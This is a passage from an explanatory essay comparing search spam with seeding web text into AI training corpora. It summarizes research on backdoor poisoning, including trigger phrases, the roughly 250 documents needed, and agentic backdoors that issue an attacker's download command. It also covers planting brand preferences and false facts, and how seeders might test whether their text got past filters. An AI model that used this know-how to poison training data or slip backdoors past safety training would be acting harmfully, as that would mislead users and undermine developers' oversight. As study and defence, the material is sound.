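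By comparison, if 100,000 pages match a search query, ten of them, or one in 10,000, reach the first page of results. Dolma 3's builders kept about one document in 26 before the quality cut, and one token in 63 survived into DCLM-Baseline. At these rates, inclusion is more than a hundred times as likely as a first-page ranking, even under a strict builder. That advantage disappears on the rare queries discussed earlier, where only a couple of pages match.

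### Where ranking comes back in

Corpus builders also rank pages, though not in response to a query. The first ranking comes before any filtering, when Common Crawl decides which sites to prioritize, because no crawler can fetch the whole web.

In 2017, Nagel (2017), in *Common Crawl's First In-House Web Graph*, announced a map of the links between 385 million hosts (a host is roughly one website or a named part of one). One product of the map was a ranked list of hosts for extending the crawl, and it used a score called harmonic centrality, which Nagel described as less open to influence from spam. Common Crawl has since marked the post as obsolete. Search Engine Land's *Crawl data analysis of 2 billion links from 90 million domains* also reports that Common Crawl has set its crawling priorities with this score since 2017. The organization still publishes the scores, and Common Crawl's *cc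 webgraph statistics* gives the formula:

H(v) = Σ 1/d(v, u)

Here *d* is the distance between sites *v* and *u*, counted in links, and the sum runs over every other site *u*. A site one link away adds 1 to the score, one two links away adds 1/2, and one three links away adds 1/3.

Under this formula, a spam farm helps less than it does under PageRank. For example, a well-connected domain that is three links away from 60 million others gets a score of 20 million from those alone. A spammer who registers 1,000 domains and links them all to one target adds at most 1,000 to the target's score, because no domain can add more than 1. Under PageRank, a farm of 1,000 pages gave its target 460 times the average score. A farm is also more expensive to build when the map is made of whole domains, because all the pages on one domain count as a single point on the map.

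Common Crawl notes that the number of pages it takes from a domain depends only partly on the domain's importance, so a high score doesn't guarantee a deep crawl. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, the file that lists what site owners want crawlers to leave alone, and tries not to overload servers. As a result, highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented. Small sites face limits too. The Nepenthes tarpit offers crawlers endless pages, but Common Crawl took only 511 of them in six monthly releases. By contrast, two sites run by the developer of Iocaine, another tarpit, supplied 4,353 distinct documents.

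Someone who starts a new website to seed a corpus must therefore still get noticed, and links help. A Common Crawl blog post describes a marketer who attributed chatbots' frequent recommendations of certain domains to these link scores. He had found a correlation, though, and well-linked sites may do well in chatbots' answers for many other reasons, including live retrieval. Comments don't have to get noticed this way because they sit on pages that the crawler already knows. HALFLIFE's figures don't apply to a seeder's own website because Graf and colleagues started with pages that Common Crawl had already collected.

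After the crawl, links lose most of their influence. Li and colleagues tested whether PageRank could pick out good training text by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the top 20% of pages by PageRank. The model scored 26.1 on a set of standard tests, while a model trained on the same kind of text without the PageRank filter scored 27.5. The best filter in the comparison was a small classifier that looks only at words and word pairs, and the model trained on its selection scored 30.2. Developers who want a capable model therefore have little reason to filter by PageRank, the signal that spam farms were built to exploit.

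The classifier also ranks pages. Li and colleagues trained it to recognize text that resembles two examples of good explanation, a set of instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. They kept the 10% of pages with the highest scores. Keeping 15% or 20% produced weaker models. Pages compete with each other when a corpus builder sets such a percentage, but the builder then converts it to a fixed score, which Gowtham and colleagues give as about 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. After that, whether a page passes depends only on its own score.

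Dolma 3's builders sorted the web pages that had survived deduplication into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 tiers by quality score. Instead of using a single cut-off, they drew a curve for each topic that set how often, if at all, text from each tier would appear in training. In an example from *Olmo 3*, the bottom 40% of pages drop out and the top 5% appear seven times each.

The topics also have unequal weights. Dolma 3's builders trained many small models on different mixtures of topics, tested each one, and calculated the mixture that should perform best. The result greatly increased the share of science, mathematics, technology and software development, and reduced the share of some other topics. A seeder who writes about a topic with a small share needs a higher quality score to get in, but can't control the weights and may not know them.

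Deduplication also requires the builder to choose which copy to keep. Dolma 3's builders chose arbitrarily among exact copies, but among near-copies they kept the one with the latest crawl date. A seeder who publishes the same page on a thousand sites will probably end up with one document, losing the repetition that makes a spam farm work. But the date rule can help someone who comments on other people's pages. An old article with a new short comment is still nearly identical to the earlier version, so the builder keeps the later crawl with the comment and drops the clean copy.

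## How many included documents does it take to change a model?

A planted document that reaches a training corpus is one among billions. If planted text must make up a fixed share of the corpus to affect the model, seeders have to publish more each time developers build a larger corpus, much as a spam farm has to grow with the web. If a fixed number of documents is enough, seeders don't have to publish more as corpora grow.

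### From a share to a number

In early pretraining experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, who planted the gibberish backdoor described earlier, set that share at 0.1%. They trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so their results could not show whether an attack needs a fixed share of the text or a fixed number of documents. Developers normally train larger models on more text, and 0.1% of a corpus the size of FineWeb would be 15 billion tokens.

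In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They increased the corpus size with the model size, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each corpus at random positions and ran every combination with three different random seeds.

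Souly and colleagues reused the gibberish backdoor, so each planted document began as ordinary text and turned into random tokens after a trigger phrase. They measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. They compared the perplexity of a model's output after 300 ordinary prompts with that of its output when the trigger followed the same prompts. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the backdoor failed with 100.

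| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues report the first and last of these shares, and the other two are calculated from their average of 1,680 tokens per planted document. The backdoor also began to work at a similar point in training at every model size, after the models had been trained on similar numbers of planted documents.

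One person could publish 250 pages in a few weeks, but the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used were fairly long, with about 420,000 tokens in total. Graf and colleagues take 250 as their target and estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million web pages to get enough comments into a corpus. Their comments were perhaps 50 tokens each. If the total amount of text matters rather than the number of documents, an attacker would need around 8,400 included comments. Souly and colleagues don't report whether shorter documents work as well.

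### Other backdoors, other amounts of clean text

The gibberish result might not hold for other backdoors, so Souly and colleagues repeated the test with one that makes a model switch from English to German. To save computing power, they used Pythia, a family of openly released models whose developers also published snapshots from the middle of training. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and varied the share of planted documents from 0.1% to 5%. At any point in training, the backdoor's success depended on how many planted documents the model had been trained on so far, regardless of their share of the data.

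The number of documents required depended somewhat on how they were spread across training. A model updates its parameters after each batch of training text. When many planted documents fell into the same batch, it took more of them to teach the model the behavior, possibly because learning it requires a certain number of separate updates. Documents from the open web would scatter across batches, so a real seeder would seldom have this problem.

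In another test the researchers took three Pythia snapshots, from about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through the original training, and trained them on batches of only planted documents. Each learned to switch languages after about four batches, so the amount of earlier clean training made little difference. At 1,024 documents per batch, four batches contain about 4,000 planted documents. Packing them so densely probably explains much of the gap between 4,000 and 250, but 250 is not a constant that applies to every backdoor and every way of planting it.

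Souly and colleagues then moved to fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example conversations. A seeder on the open web can't reach this stage, since developers choose the examples privately, but it is a cheap place to vary the amount of clean data. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. With β planted examples in a dataset of *n*, this formula fitted the results closely:

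success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Setting the success rate to 80% and solving for β gives about 30 planted examples when *n* is 1,000 and about 34 when *n* is 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so these numbers illustrate the weak dependence on *n* and shouldn't be treated as predictions. For the Pythia experiments, the best formula didn't include dataset size.

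### Why a rare trigger may need only a fixed number

A language model learns by predicting the next token, and a simple approximation is that it ends up copying the frequencies in its training text. After a given context, the chance that it continues in the way the seeder wants would then be:

P(planted continuation) = planted / (planted + contrary)

Here "planted" is the number of training documents that continue that context the way the seeder wants, and "contrary" is the number that continue it any other way. If the trigger is a phrase that nobody else uses, no document contradicts the planted ones, so the fraction is 1 whether the corpus has 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. The model must still see the pattern often enough to learn it, which may be why 100 documents failed.

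An ordinary question has no such protection. If 2,000 pages in a corpus call one carmaker more reliable than its rival, and a seeder adds 250 that claim the opposite, the planted pages are 11% of the total on that question. In a corpus ten times larger with the same mix, 20,000 pages would favor the first carmaker, and the same 250 would make up 1.2%. The seeder would need 2,500 planted pages to get back to 11%.

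This explanation fits the results, but Souly and colleagues mention another, which is that larger models learn from fewer examples. That could offset the dilution in a larger corpus. In their runs with half and double the usual text, however, the model stayed the same size while the clean text varied fourfold, and 250 documents still worked. Faster learning in larger models may well contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation.

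### Whether a backdoor lasts

A backdoor planted during pretraining is of little use to an attacker if it disappears before anyone uses the model. Souly and colleagues are cautious about whether theirs would last. When they trained their Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had planted it. They did not put any model through realistic post-training, and they studied only a few simple behaviors. One of these, producing gibberish, is low-stakes because it is unlikely to deceive a user.

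The researchers did try a small imitation of safety training. They used German output as a stand-in for harmful output and trained the models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had acquired its backdoor in fine-tuning, about 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero. The test probably overstates how well this defense would work, because the training targeted the behavior that the researchers had planted. A developer who suspects nothing would be unlikely to include training against, for example, sudden gibberish. In the earlier work by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, gibberish backdoors survived post-training, while backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly did not.

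Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through a much fuller training process. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, then turned each into an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. To do this, they post-trained the models on clean data in three stages: example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. The backdoor made the agent issue a command to download and run an attacker's program. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the command.

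With 0.1% of the corpus planted, the backdoor survived post-training. In the largest model, it worked on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might contain, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that someone had to insert into what the agent read. The first stage of post-training raised the success rate, because the model had to learn the format of a conversation before the backdoor could show. Later stages changed it little. Larger models were more vulnerable. With the ordinary trigger, the success rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% at 1.7 billion.

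The rare string did far worse than the ordinary text, so a lack of competing documents can't be the only factor. The tests also differed in that the ordinary text was part of the user's request, while the rare string appeared in an unrelated task and the agent had to be diverted from that task.

These amounts are much larger than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues equate 0.0005% of their corpus with 2,500 planted documents, so 0.1% is about 500,000. They also tested smaller shares in single runs with the rare string and the 4-billion-parameter model. The backdoor worked on 20.0% of prompts at 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. Success should not rise when the number of planted documents falls, so chance evidently affects the two lower figures.

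The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, roughly as much text as the 250 that Souly and colleagues planted. Those 250 reliably made a model produce gibberish right after pretraining, while the 2,500 made a fully post-trained model produce a dangerous command on about one prompt in seventy, with 32 attempts per prompt. The behaviors differ too much for a direct comparison, but planting a backdoor evidently takes far less text than making a complicated one survive post-training.

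A saboteur who wants a simple backdoor can therefore come close to succeeding through inclusion alone, and repeating the text seems to make the backdoor last longer. Sabotage without a trigger is harder. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that when planted text is meant to make a model worse at everything, the damage grows as a power of the text's share of the corpus. They had to use larger shares than backdoor experiments do.

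### Shifting a preference between brands

Graf and colleagues tested a goal closer to a marketer's. They wrote 60 short question-and-answer passages for each of three pairs of companies: the two pairs mentioned earlier, and Pfizer and Moderna. All the passages for a pair favored the same company, for reasons such as comfort or safety. For each pair, they planted 40 passages and kept 20 for testing. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens of Dolma 3's web text per parameter. Planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

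The score is the share of test passages in which the model preferred the company that the planted text favored. Models trained on clean text scored between 51% and 57%, close to no preference. Planted text raised the score by up to about 20 points. Post-training on ordinary chat and safety examples then removed most of the shift in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift at the highest rate of planted text, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

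The table lists all 15 combinations of model size and rate in order of the amount of planted text. Graf and colleagues don't give these amounts, which are calculated here as 40 times the number of parameters times the rate.

| Planted tokens | Parameters | Rate | Shift before post-training (points) | Shift after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 150 million | 0.001% | 4.7 | 3.1 |
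| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 1.0 million | 260 million | 0.01% | 15.1 | 2.9 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |
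| 6.0 million | 150 million | 0.1% | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 10.4 million | 260 million | 0.1% | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 28.4 million | 709 million | 0.1% | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 52.0 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before post-training, the shift follows the amount of planted text fairly closely. About 260,000 tokens moved the smallest model by 9.5 points, and about 284,000 moved a model eleven times larger by 11.1 points, although the planted share was ten times smaller in the larger model's corpus. With 2.6 and 2.8 million tokens, the same two models moved by 18.6 and 17.6 points. Models with the same planted share of 0.001% moved by anywhere from 3.0 to 11.2 points, which is more variation than we would expect if the share determined the effect. So even a preference may depend more on the amount of planted text than on its share of the corpus, contrary to the argument about competing text.

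The evidence is weak for several reasons. The shifts level off near 20 points, and nearly all the larger amounts reach that ceiling, so we can learn little from their agreement. Larger models were also trained on larger corpora in every run, and if larger models learn more from each example, that could hide a real effect of dilution. The score is based on 20 test passages for each of three pairs, too few for a difference of a point or two to mean much. Finally, many web pages mention Boeing or Airbus, for example, but probably few state outright that one is better than the other, so a corpus ten times larger may add little that contradicts the planted text.

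Repetition also contributed. If a passage is about 50 tokens long, 260,000 tokens contain about 5,200 passages. Each pair had only 40 different passages, so the model was trained on each one about 130 times. Deduplication applies to whole documents, so it wouldn't necessarily remove a comment posted under 130 different articles.

After post-training, the amount of planted text hardly matters. In the largest model, the shift was 2.3 points with 520,000 planted tokens and 2.6 points with 52 million. Graf and colleagues also tested passages without labels marking who asks and who answers. Before post-training, these worked almost as well as the labeled ones, but afterwards they had practically no effect on the two largest models (0.1 and −0.3 points at the highest rate). The small effect that labeled passages kept in those models may therefore depend on the planted text looking like a conversation.

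On this evidence, a marketer who gets text into a corpus can change the pretrained model but has little effect on the finished assistant. The models were tiny by current standards, and the trend may not continue in models a thousand times larger. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for backdoors, which survived better in larger models. One possible reason for the difference is that ordinary chat examples gradually change how a model answers ordinary questions but never affect how it responds to prompts that contain a trigger.

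### Facts that other text contradicts

Unlike a brand preference, which is a matter of opinion, a false claim about the capital of France has to overcome a large amount of text that states the truth. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) measured how the share of false text affects a model's knowledge of such facts. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-established facts. Some documents stated the fact correctly, and others gave a plausible wrong answer, such as that the tiger is the fastest animal.

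| Share of documents with the wrong answer | Answers that matched the wrong version afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, and about 64% in the largest model |

Even when half of the documents were false, the models gave the false answer less than a third of the time, presumably because they had already learned the correct answers in their original pretraining. Answers stayed stable for long stretches of training and then flipped within a short period.

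These percentages are shares of text on the topic, and a seeder can reach a high share of a topic with a tiny share of the whole corpus. But the training text contained only the 52 facts, so they were much more concentrated than they would be in a web corpus. The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of the share of false documents from the effect of their number, because every run had the same training length and a higher share meant more false documents.

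One of its findings was that concrete, familiar facts shifted more than specialized ones, which complicates the idea that data voids are the easiest targets. In this experiment, though, every fact received similar coverage during the added training. On the web, far more pages state a familiar fact correctly, and a seeder would have to outweigh them.

Which of two versions of a fact a model favors depends on more than how often each appears. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested this with models of 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters, trained from scratch on mathematical text in which each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a corrupted one. A model that only copied frequencies would favor each solution half the time. The paper reports that the larger models favored the correct answer even when the false answers followed a learnable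 rule. Mathematics may be a special case, because correct solutions obey common rules that help a model predict many problems. No such rule determines which carmaker is more reliable, so a seeder should find it harder to plant lies about mathematics than about cars.

Plausibility matters for a similar reason. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B Instruct accept 24 false claims, one at a time. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as invented news articles, academic papers and textbook chapters, and fine-tuned the model on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The model then used many of the claims in other tasks. For example, after training on the claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, it could use the wrong temperature in code for a smart oven. It also often defended such claims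 in an argument with another model.

The method worked less well for claims that clash with basic knowledge, such as a law of gravity in which the force falls with the cube of the distance. The model used the false law to solve physics problems but called it wrong when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Documents of many different kinds made the model apply a claim more widely than paraphrases of a single description did. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models choose between conflicting claims by how often each one appears, or by favoring sources that look trustworthy.

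The experiment fine-tuned a finished assistant, so its 40,000 documents made up half of the training data at that stage. If a propagandist published the same documents on the web, they would be diluted in a pretraining corpus of billions, and the model would still go through post-training. The experiment shows how firmly a model can hold a planted claim, but not how many documents it would take to plant one during pretraining.

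Later training may also remove less than it seems to. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained models on false claims from Facebook and then on corrections. In some cases, a corrected model gave the right factual answer again but still made poor decisions on tasks that depended on it, while a model that received the same corrections but had never read the misinformation did well. A test that only asks about the fact could miss this.

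A propagandist therefore has to do more than get a document included. The number of documents, their variety and the amount of honest text on the same topic all seem to matter. None of these experiments measured how many documents it takes to overturn a well-covered fact in a corpus built from the web. Fewer should be enough in a data void, but a claim that contradicts common knowledge is unlikely to succeed anywhere.

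### Changing a model's character

The experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, used much more text than any of the others. The planted documents made up about 1% of the training tokens, with 5 billion added to 500 billion in pretraining and 500 million added to 50 billion in midtraining, a shorter final phase with better text. That came to roughly 7.5 million documents, or about 2,800 for each of the 2,671 test scenarios they covered.

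The effect carried over to scenarios that none of the planted documents covered, where misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the corpus was less effective. It meant replacing more than 9% of the pretraining documents, and the rate of misaligned choices on the original scenarios fell only to 31%.

Adding the same amount of text about misbehaving AI raised misaligned choices only from 45% to 51%, and had no effect on scenarios the documents did not cover. After post-training, this model behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behavior more easily if the model was trained on examples of it early on. Developers shouldn't count on this, though, because the increase lasted through post-training when the researchers added the text near the end of training.

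Most of the improvement remained after post-training. When the prompt included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The effect persisted much better than the brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' study. However, the post-training was fairly light and left out the reinforcement learning that developers now use. The test also had the models choose between two written options and did not observe how they act.

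Tice and colleagues found that a smaller amount of planted text can work nearly as well if it comes late in training. With 500 million planted tokens in the last 1% of pretraining, 15.2% of the post-trained model's choices were misaligned, compared with 13.2% when ten times as much was spread over all of training. Developers can time planted text this way because they control the order of the training data, but a volunteer with a website cannot.

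They leave open whether a fixed number of documents would be enough for larger models, and the answer greatly changes how many she would need. Their documents averaged about 730 tokens. If the share of the corpus matters, 1% of a corpus as large as FineWeb would be 150 billion tokens, or around 200 million documents of that length. If the number of documents matters, 7.5 million might be enough, or perhaps 700,000 if they happened to come late in training.

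One person writing by hand could not reach even the smallest of these figures, but a group generating text with language models could. A team called Hyperstition had already assembled hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI, and Tice and colleagues used them in some of their experiments. Hyperstition gave them to the researchers directly, so the stories didn't have to be crawled, pass filters or wait for a corpus builder to include them.

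## How can each of them tell whether it worked?

A search spammer can type a query and see where the page ranks. Google also gives website owners free reports through Search Console. Google's *An improved way to view your recent performance data in Search Console* (2024) introduced a view of the last 24 hours, delayed by only a few hours, that shows each page's appearances in the results, clicks and average position by query and country. The spammer can also check sales in the shop's own records.

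The spammer can then change the page and look again. Google first has to recrawl the page, which it says takes from a few days to a few weeks. At two weeks per attempt, a spammer gets 26 attempts a year. Google's *Detecting spam to bring you relevant and reliable results* explains that Google also tries to alert a page's creator when its staff penalize the page, and that the creator can fix the problem and ask for another review. Google (2021) observed some spammers hacking websites, registering as the owners in Search Console and asking Google to index the spam pages.

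A corpus seeder has to wait for a crawler to visit, a company to build a corpus, and a developer to train and release a model. Seeders who run their own websites can see crawlers' visits in their server logs, but people who comment on other sites can't. Nobody tells a seeder that a page failed a filter. When DFRLab tested for propaganda in training data in 2026, it used Llama 3.1 405B Base because few models of that size are available without post-training. That model's training data ended in December 2023, so the test couldn't cover pages first published in the two years before it.

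### When search engines are slow too

A spammer notices a drop in the rankings at once but may wait months to learn whether a repair has worked. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google March 2026 Spam Update Unleashed (& Finished)* (2026) quotes Google's guidance that a site that dropped in the rankings may recover only after Google's systems have observed it following the rules over a period of months.

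An engine could also delay feedback on purpose. A Google patent, based on an application from June 2005, addresses the problem that spammers who add links see the effect as soon as the engine publishes a new rank. The patent proposes moving the page through a series of temporary ranks instead. In one version, the rank moves like a weight on a damped spring and takes about 70 days to settle. In another, a page that gains links falls for about 20 days and then rises. If the spammer reacts to these confusing changes, the reaction helps the engine recognize the manipulation. The patent doesn't prove that Google used the method, but it shows that the inventors thought quick feedback was valuable enough to spammers to be worth disrupting. Seeders don't get quick feedback either, though corpus builders don't withhold it on purpose.

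### Is the page in the archive?

Anyone can look up a web address in Common Crawl's public index. If the address is there, Common Crawl's crawler has fetched the page. The archived copy may still lack the text, because some pages load it with scripts that the crawler doesn't run. DFRLab found no article text in the archived pages it checked from the Glassbridge network. A corpus builder's filters may also remove a complete copy. Searching an open corpus such as FineWeb, as the tarpit study did, shows whether the corpus contains a page, but most AI companies don't publish their corpora.

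A search that finds no captures of a site doesn't prove that the site is missing from the crawl. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* describes an investigation by Alex Reisner of The Atlantic. Searches for nytimes.com in the crawls from 2013 to 2022 returned "no captures", although most of those crawls contained the newspaper's articles. Reisner found wrong results for more than 1,000 other domains. At least one publisher had used the search tool and concluded that Common Crawl had removed its content.

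Common Crawl answered that a "no captures" result reflects how it generates its indexes, not what it stores. It can't edit its archive files after publication, so it responds to removal requests by hiding the addresses in its public tools and leaving them out of later crawls. Most of the wrong results were for publishers, many of which had sent legal requests, so the index is probably more reliable for an obscure site that never asked for removal. But a page missing from Common Crawl could still reach a model through an AI company's own crawler.

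### Can the model recite the text?

An auditor can give a model the opening sentence of a known text and check whether it continues word for word. This works best on a model without post-training, because post-training hides much of what a model would otherwise repeat. If the model reproduces a long and distinctive passage, its training data almost certainly contained that passage, though perhaps in a copy on another site.

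A model's failure to recite a page is much weaker evidence that the page was left out of training. DFRLab got Meta's model to reproduce an article from one Russian outlet almost exactly but got nothing from another, and concluded from the second result that archiving doesn't guarantee use in training. That is correct, but this test can't establish it, because Meta's filters may have removed the pages or the model may have trained on them without memorizing any. DFRLab suggests that the first article was easy to recover because Common Crawl had archived it many times.

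Recitation tests also miss belief shifts, because a model can pick up a claim from many differently worded documents without memorizing any of them. In the brand experiment, Graf and colleagues found a shift even on passages they had kept out of the training data, so the models had learned more than the exact wording. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents worked better than paraphrases, and such documents would leave little for a recitation test to detect. Conversely, a model may be able to recite an article and still contradict it when a user asks about the subject.

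### Do the answers change?

To detect a belief shift, a tester has to question the model on the subject with live retrieval turned off, since otherwise the chatbot may be quoting a page it has just found. The tester also needs to know how the model would have answered without the planted text. Graf and colleagues could train a clean copy of every model for comparison. After post-training, their smallest clean model chose the attacker's brand 56.5% of the time, more often than any of the six poisoned models with 709 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Without the clean copies, a tester might have mistaken the unpoisoned model for the poisoned one.

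A seeder can't obtain a clean copy of a commercial model and has to compare it with an earlier release. Suppose the seeder asks each release *n* separate questions, and each picks the seeder's brand about half the time. Chance alone then produces a typical difference (the standard error) of:

√(0.25/n + 0.25/n) ≈ 0.71/√n

A shift should be at least twice its standard error to stand out from chance. The highest rate of planted text shifted Graf and colleagues' largest model by 19.0 points before post-training, which about 55 questions would be enough to detect. After post-training, the shift was only 2.6 points, which would take about 3,000 questions to detect. Rewording one question 3,000 times wouldn't be enough, because the answers would tend to agree with one another. A developer also changes many other things between releases, so even a clear difference wouldn't prove that the seeder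 caused it. If the answers don't change, the text may never have reached the corpus, it may have been too scarce to matter, or post-training may have removed its effect.

A backdoor is much easier for its author to check. If the model answers normally until the user types a phrase that nobody else uses, and then produces gibberish, the backdoor is very likely the cause. In their language-switching experiments, Souly and colleagues also confirmed that phrases closely resembling the trigger did not set off the backdoor. An outside auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test.

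### Rehearsing in advance

Seeders can partly make up for the lack of feedback by building a rough copy of the pipeline from published filtering tools. They can run a page through these tools before posting it and learn immediately whether it would pass, much as a spammer learns a page's rank. This feedback did little to help Graf and colleagues' comments, but it may be more useful on seeders' own websites, where they control all the text. Graf and colleagues leave open how far an attacker could exploit this feedback.

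Text that passes one set of filters may fail another, since some are far stricter. A seeder can look up which filters an open model's builders used, but has to guess for a closed model.

An attacker can also train two copies of a small model, one with the planted text and one without, and compare them, which a commercial model doesn't allow. But the results may not hold for large models. After post-training, Graf and colleagues' brand preference was weaker in larger models, while Hu and colleagues' backdoor was stronger, so a test on a very small model would make a marketer's chances look better than they are and a saboteur's look worse.

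Stand-ins are more informative about simple backdoors, since Souly and colleagues found that it took about the same number of documents to backdoor models of very different sizes. But a test on a stand-in can only estimate what would happen if the text got into the corpus. It can't show whether a company's crawler collected the page, whether private filters kept it or how the company's post-training changed the model.

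### What search engines and corpus builders measure

Google judges its defenses mainly by what searchers see. Its search spam reports include the number of spam pages it discovers and the share of visits from its results that lead to spam-free pages.

| Year covered | Published | Spam pages discovered per day | Visits without spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | June 2020 | more than 25 billion | more than 99% |
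| 2020 | April 2021 | 40 billion | more than 99% |
| 2022 | April 2023 | not given | more than 99% |

These are Google's own estimates (Google, 2020, 2021, 2023). The rise from 25 to 40 billion may mean that spammers published more, or that Google became better at finding their pages. For 2022, Google instead reported that SpamBrain, its AI spam detection system, had caught five times as many spam sites as in 2021.

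The share of spam-free visits is a sensible measure for a search engine, because a spam page that nobody opens does searchers little harm. But unvisited pages don't affect the percentage, so Google could reach 100% while those pages entered training corpora. The count of spam pages wouldn't reveal a seeder either. Even if Google classified all 250 documents of a backdoor attack as spam, they would be one in 160 million of the spam pages it finds in a day.

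Corpus builders mostly judge a filter by training a model on the text it keeps and scoring that model on standard tests. Li and colleagues rejected PageRank as a filter on this basis. The scores show whether the text makes a model more capable, but a few hundred planted documents barely affect that. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, poisoned models did about as well on standard tests as models trained without the planted examples, and behaved normally when the trigger was absent. Tests of general ability are also unlikely to include questions about which carmaker is more reliable, so they would not detect most shifts in a model's beliefs.

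Planted documents may not reach the model used to test a filter. Li and colleagues compared filters using models with 1.4 billion parameters. At the common rate of 20 tokens per parameter, such a model trains on 28 billion tokens, or about 0.7% of the 3.8 trillion in DCLM-Baseline. If a seeder had planted 250 documents in that corpus, the test model would train on about two on average. A filter that removed every planted document would score no better than one that let them all through, so a builder who chooses by score has no reason to prefer the safer filter.

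### Who gains from slow feedback?

Slow feedback should deter people who need to make money. If the counterfeiters described earlier had to wait for a new model, they would pay for the whole operation before learning whether it brought in any customers.

Live retrieval also gives marketers a quicker alternative. In June 2026, Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* announced reports that show, hour by hour, how often a site's pages appear in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google first offered them to a limited group of sites, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More* later described them as available much more widely, but without data on clicks or queries. A marketer who wants chatbots to mention a product can check these numbers every day, but no comparable report exists for training data.

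A long wait for results is less of a problem for seeders who don't depend on sales. A government agency can pay a contractor for publishing pages whether or not anyone buys anything, and a volunteer who hopes to improve future models may not expect a return. The lack of evidence may even benefit the contractor, because the client can't easily show that the money had no effect. Slow feedback may therefore leave corpus seeding to propagandists and idealists, whose pages are also harder to recognize because they lack an obvious commercial motive.

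But patience doesn't help these actors learn from their mistakes. An organization could publish for years in a format that crawlers can't read and never find out unless someone checked the archive. Souly and colleagues point out that a defender can examine both the dataset and the finished model after the attacker has had to choose the planted text. A seeder can't withdraw a page from archive files that Common Crawl has already published, so investigators can search those files years later with methods that didn't exist when the seeder wrote the page.

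## Do real propaganda networks aim at ranking or at inclusion?

The Pravda network is the best-known propaganda operation that may be writing for language models. Its nearly identical websites copy pro-Russian material from other sources, translate it by machine and post it under addresses for particular countries, languages or heads of state. The sites have no connection with the Russian media outlets called *Pravda* ("truth"), according to DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025). Viginum, a French government agency that tracks foreign information operations, knew of five domains when it reported on the network in February 2024. A year later the American Sunlight Project (ASP) counted 97 sites under 182 domains and subdomains.

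### Output and audience

ASP estimated the network's output by picking ten of the 97 sites at random and counting the articles each published in 48 hours. The ten sites published 2,134 articles, an average of about 213 each. ASP scaled this up to all the sites over a full year and got more than 3.6 million articles.

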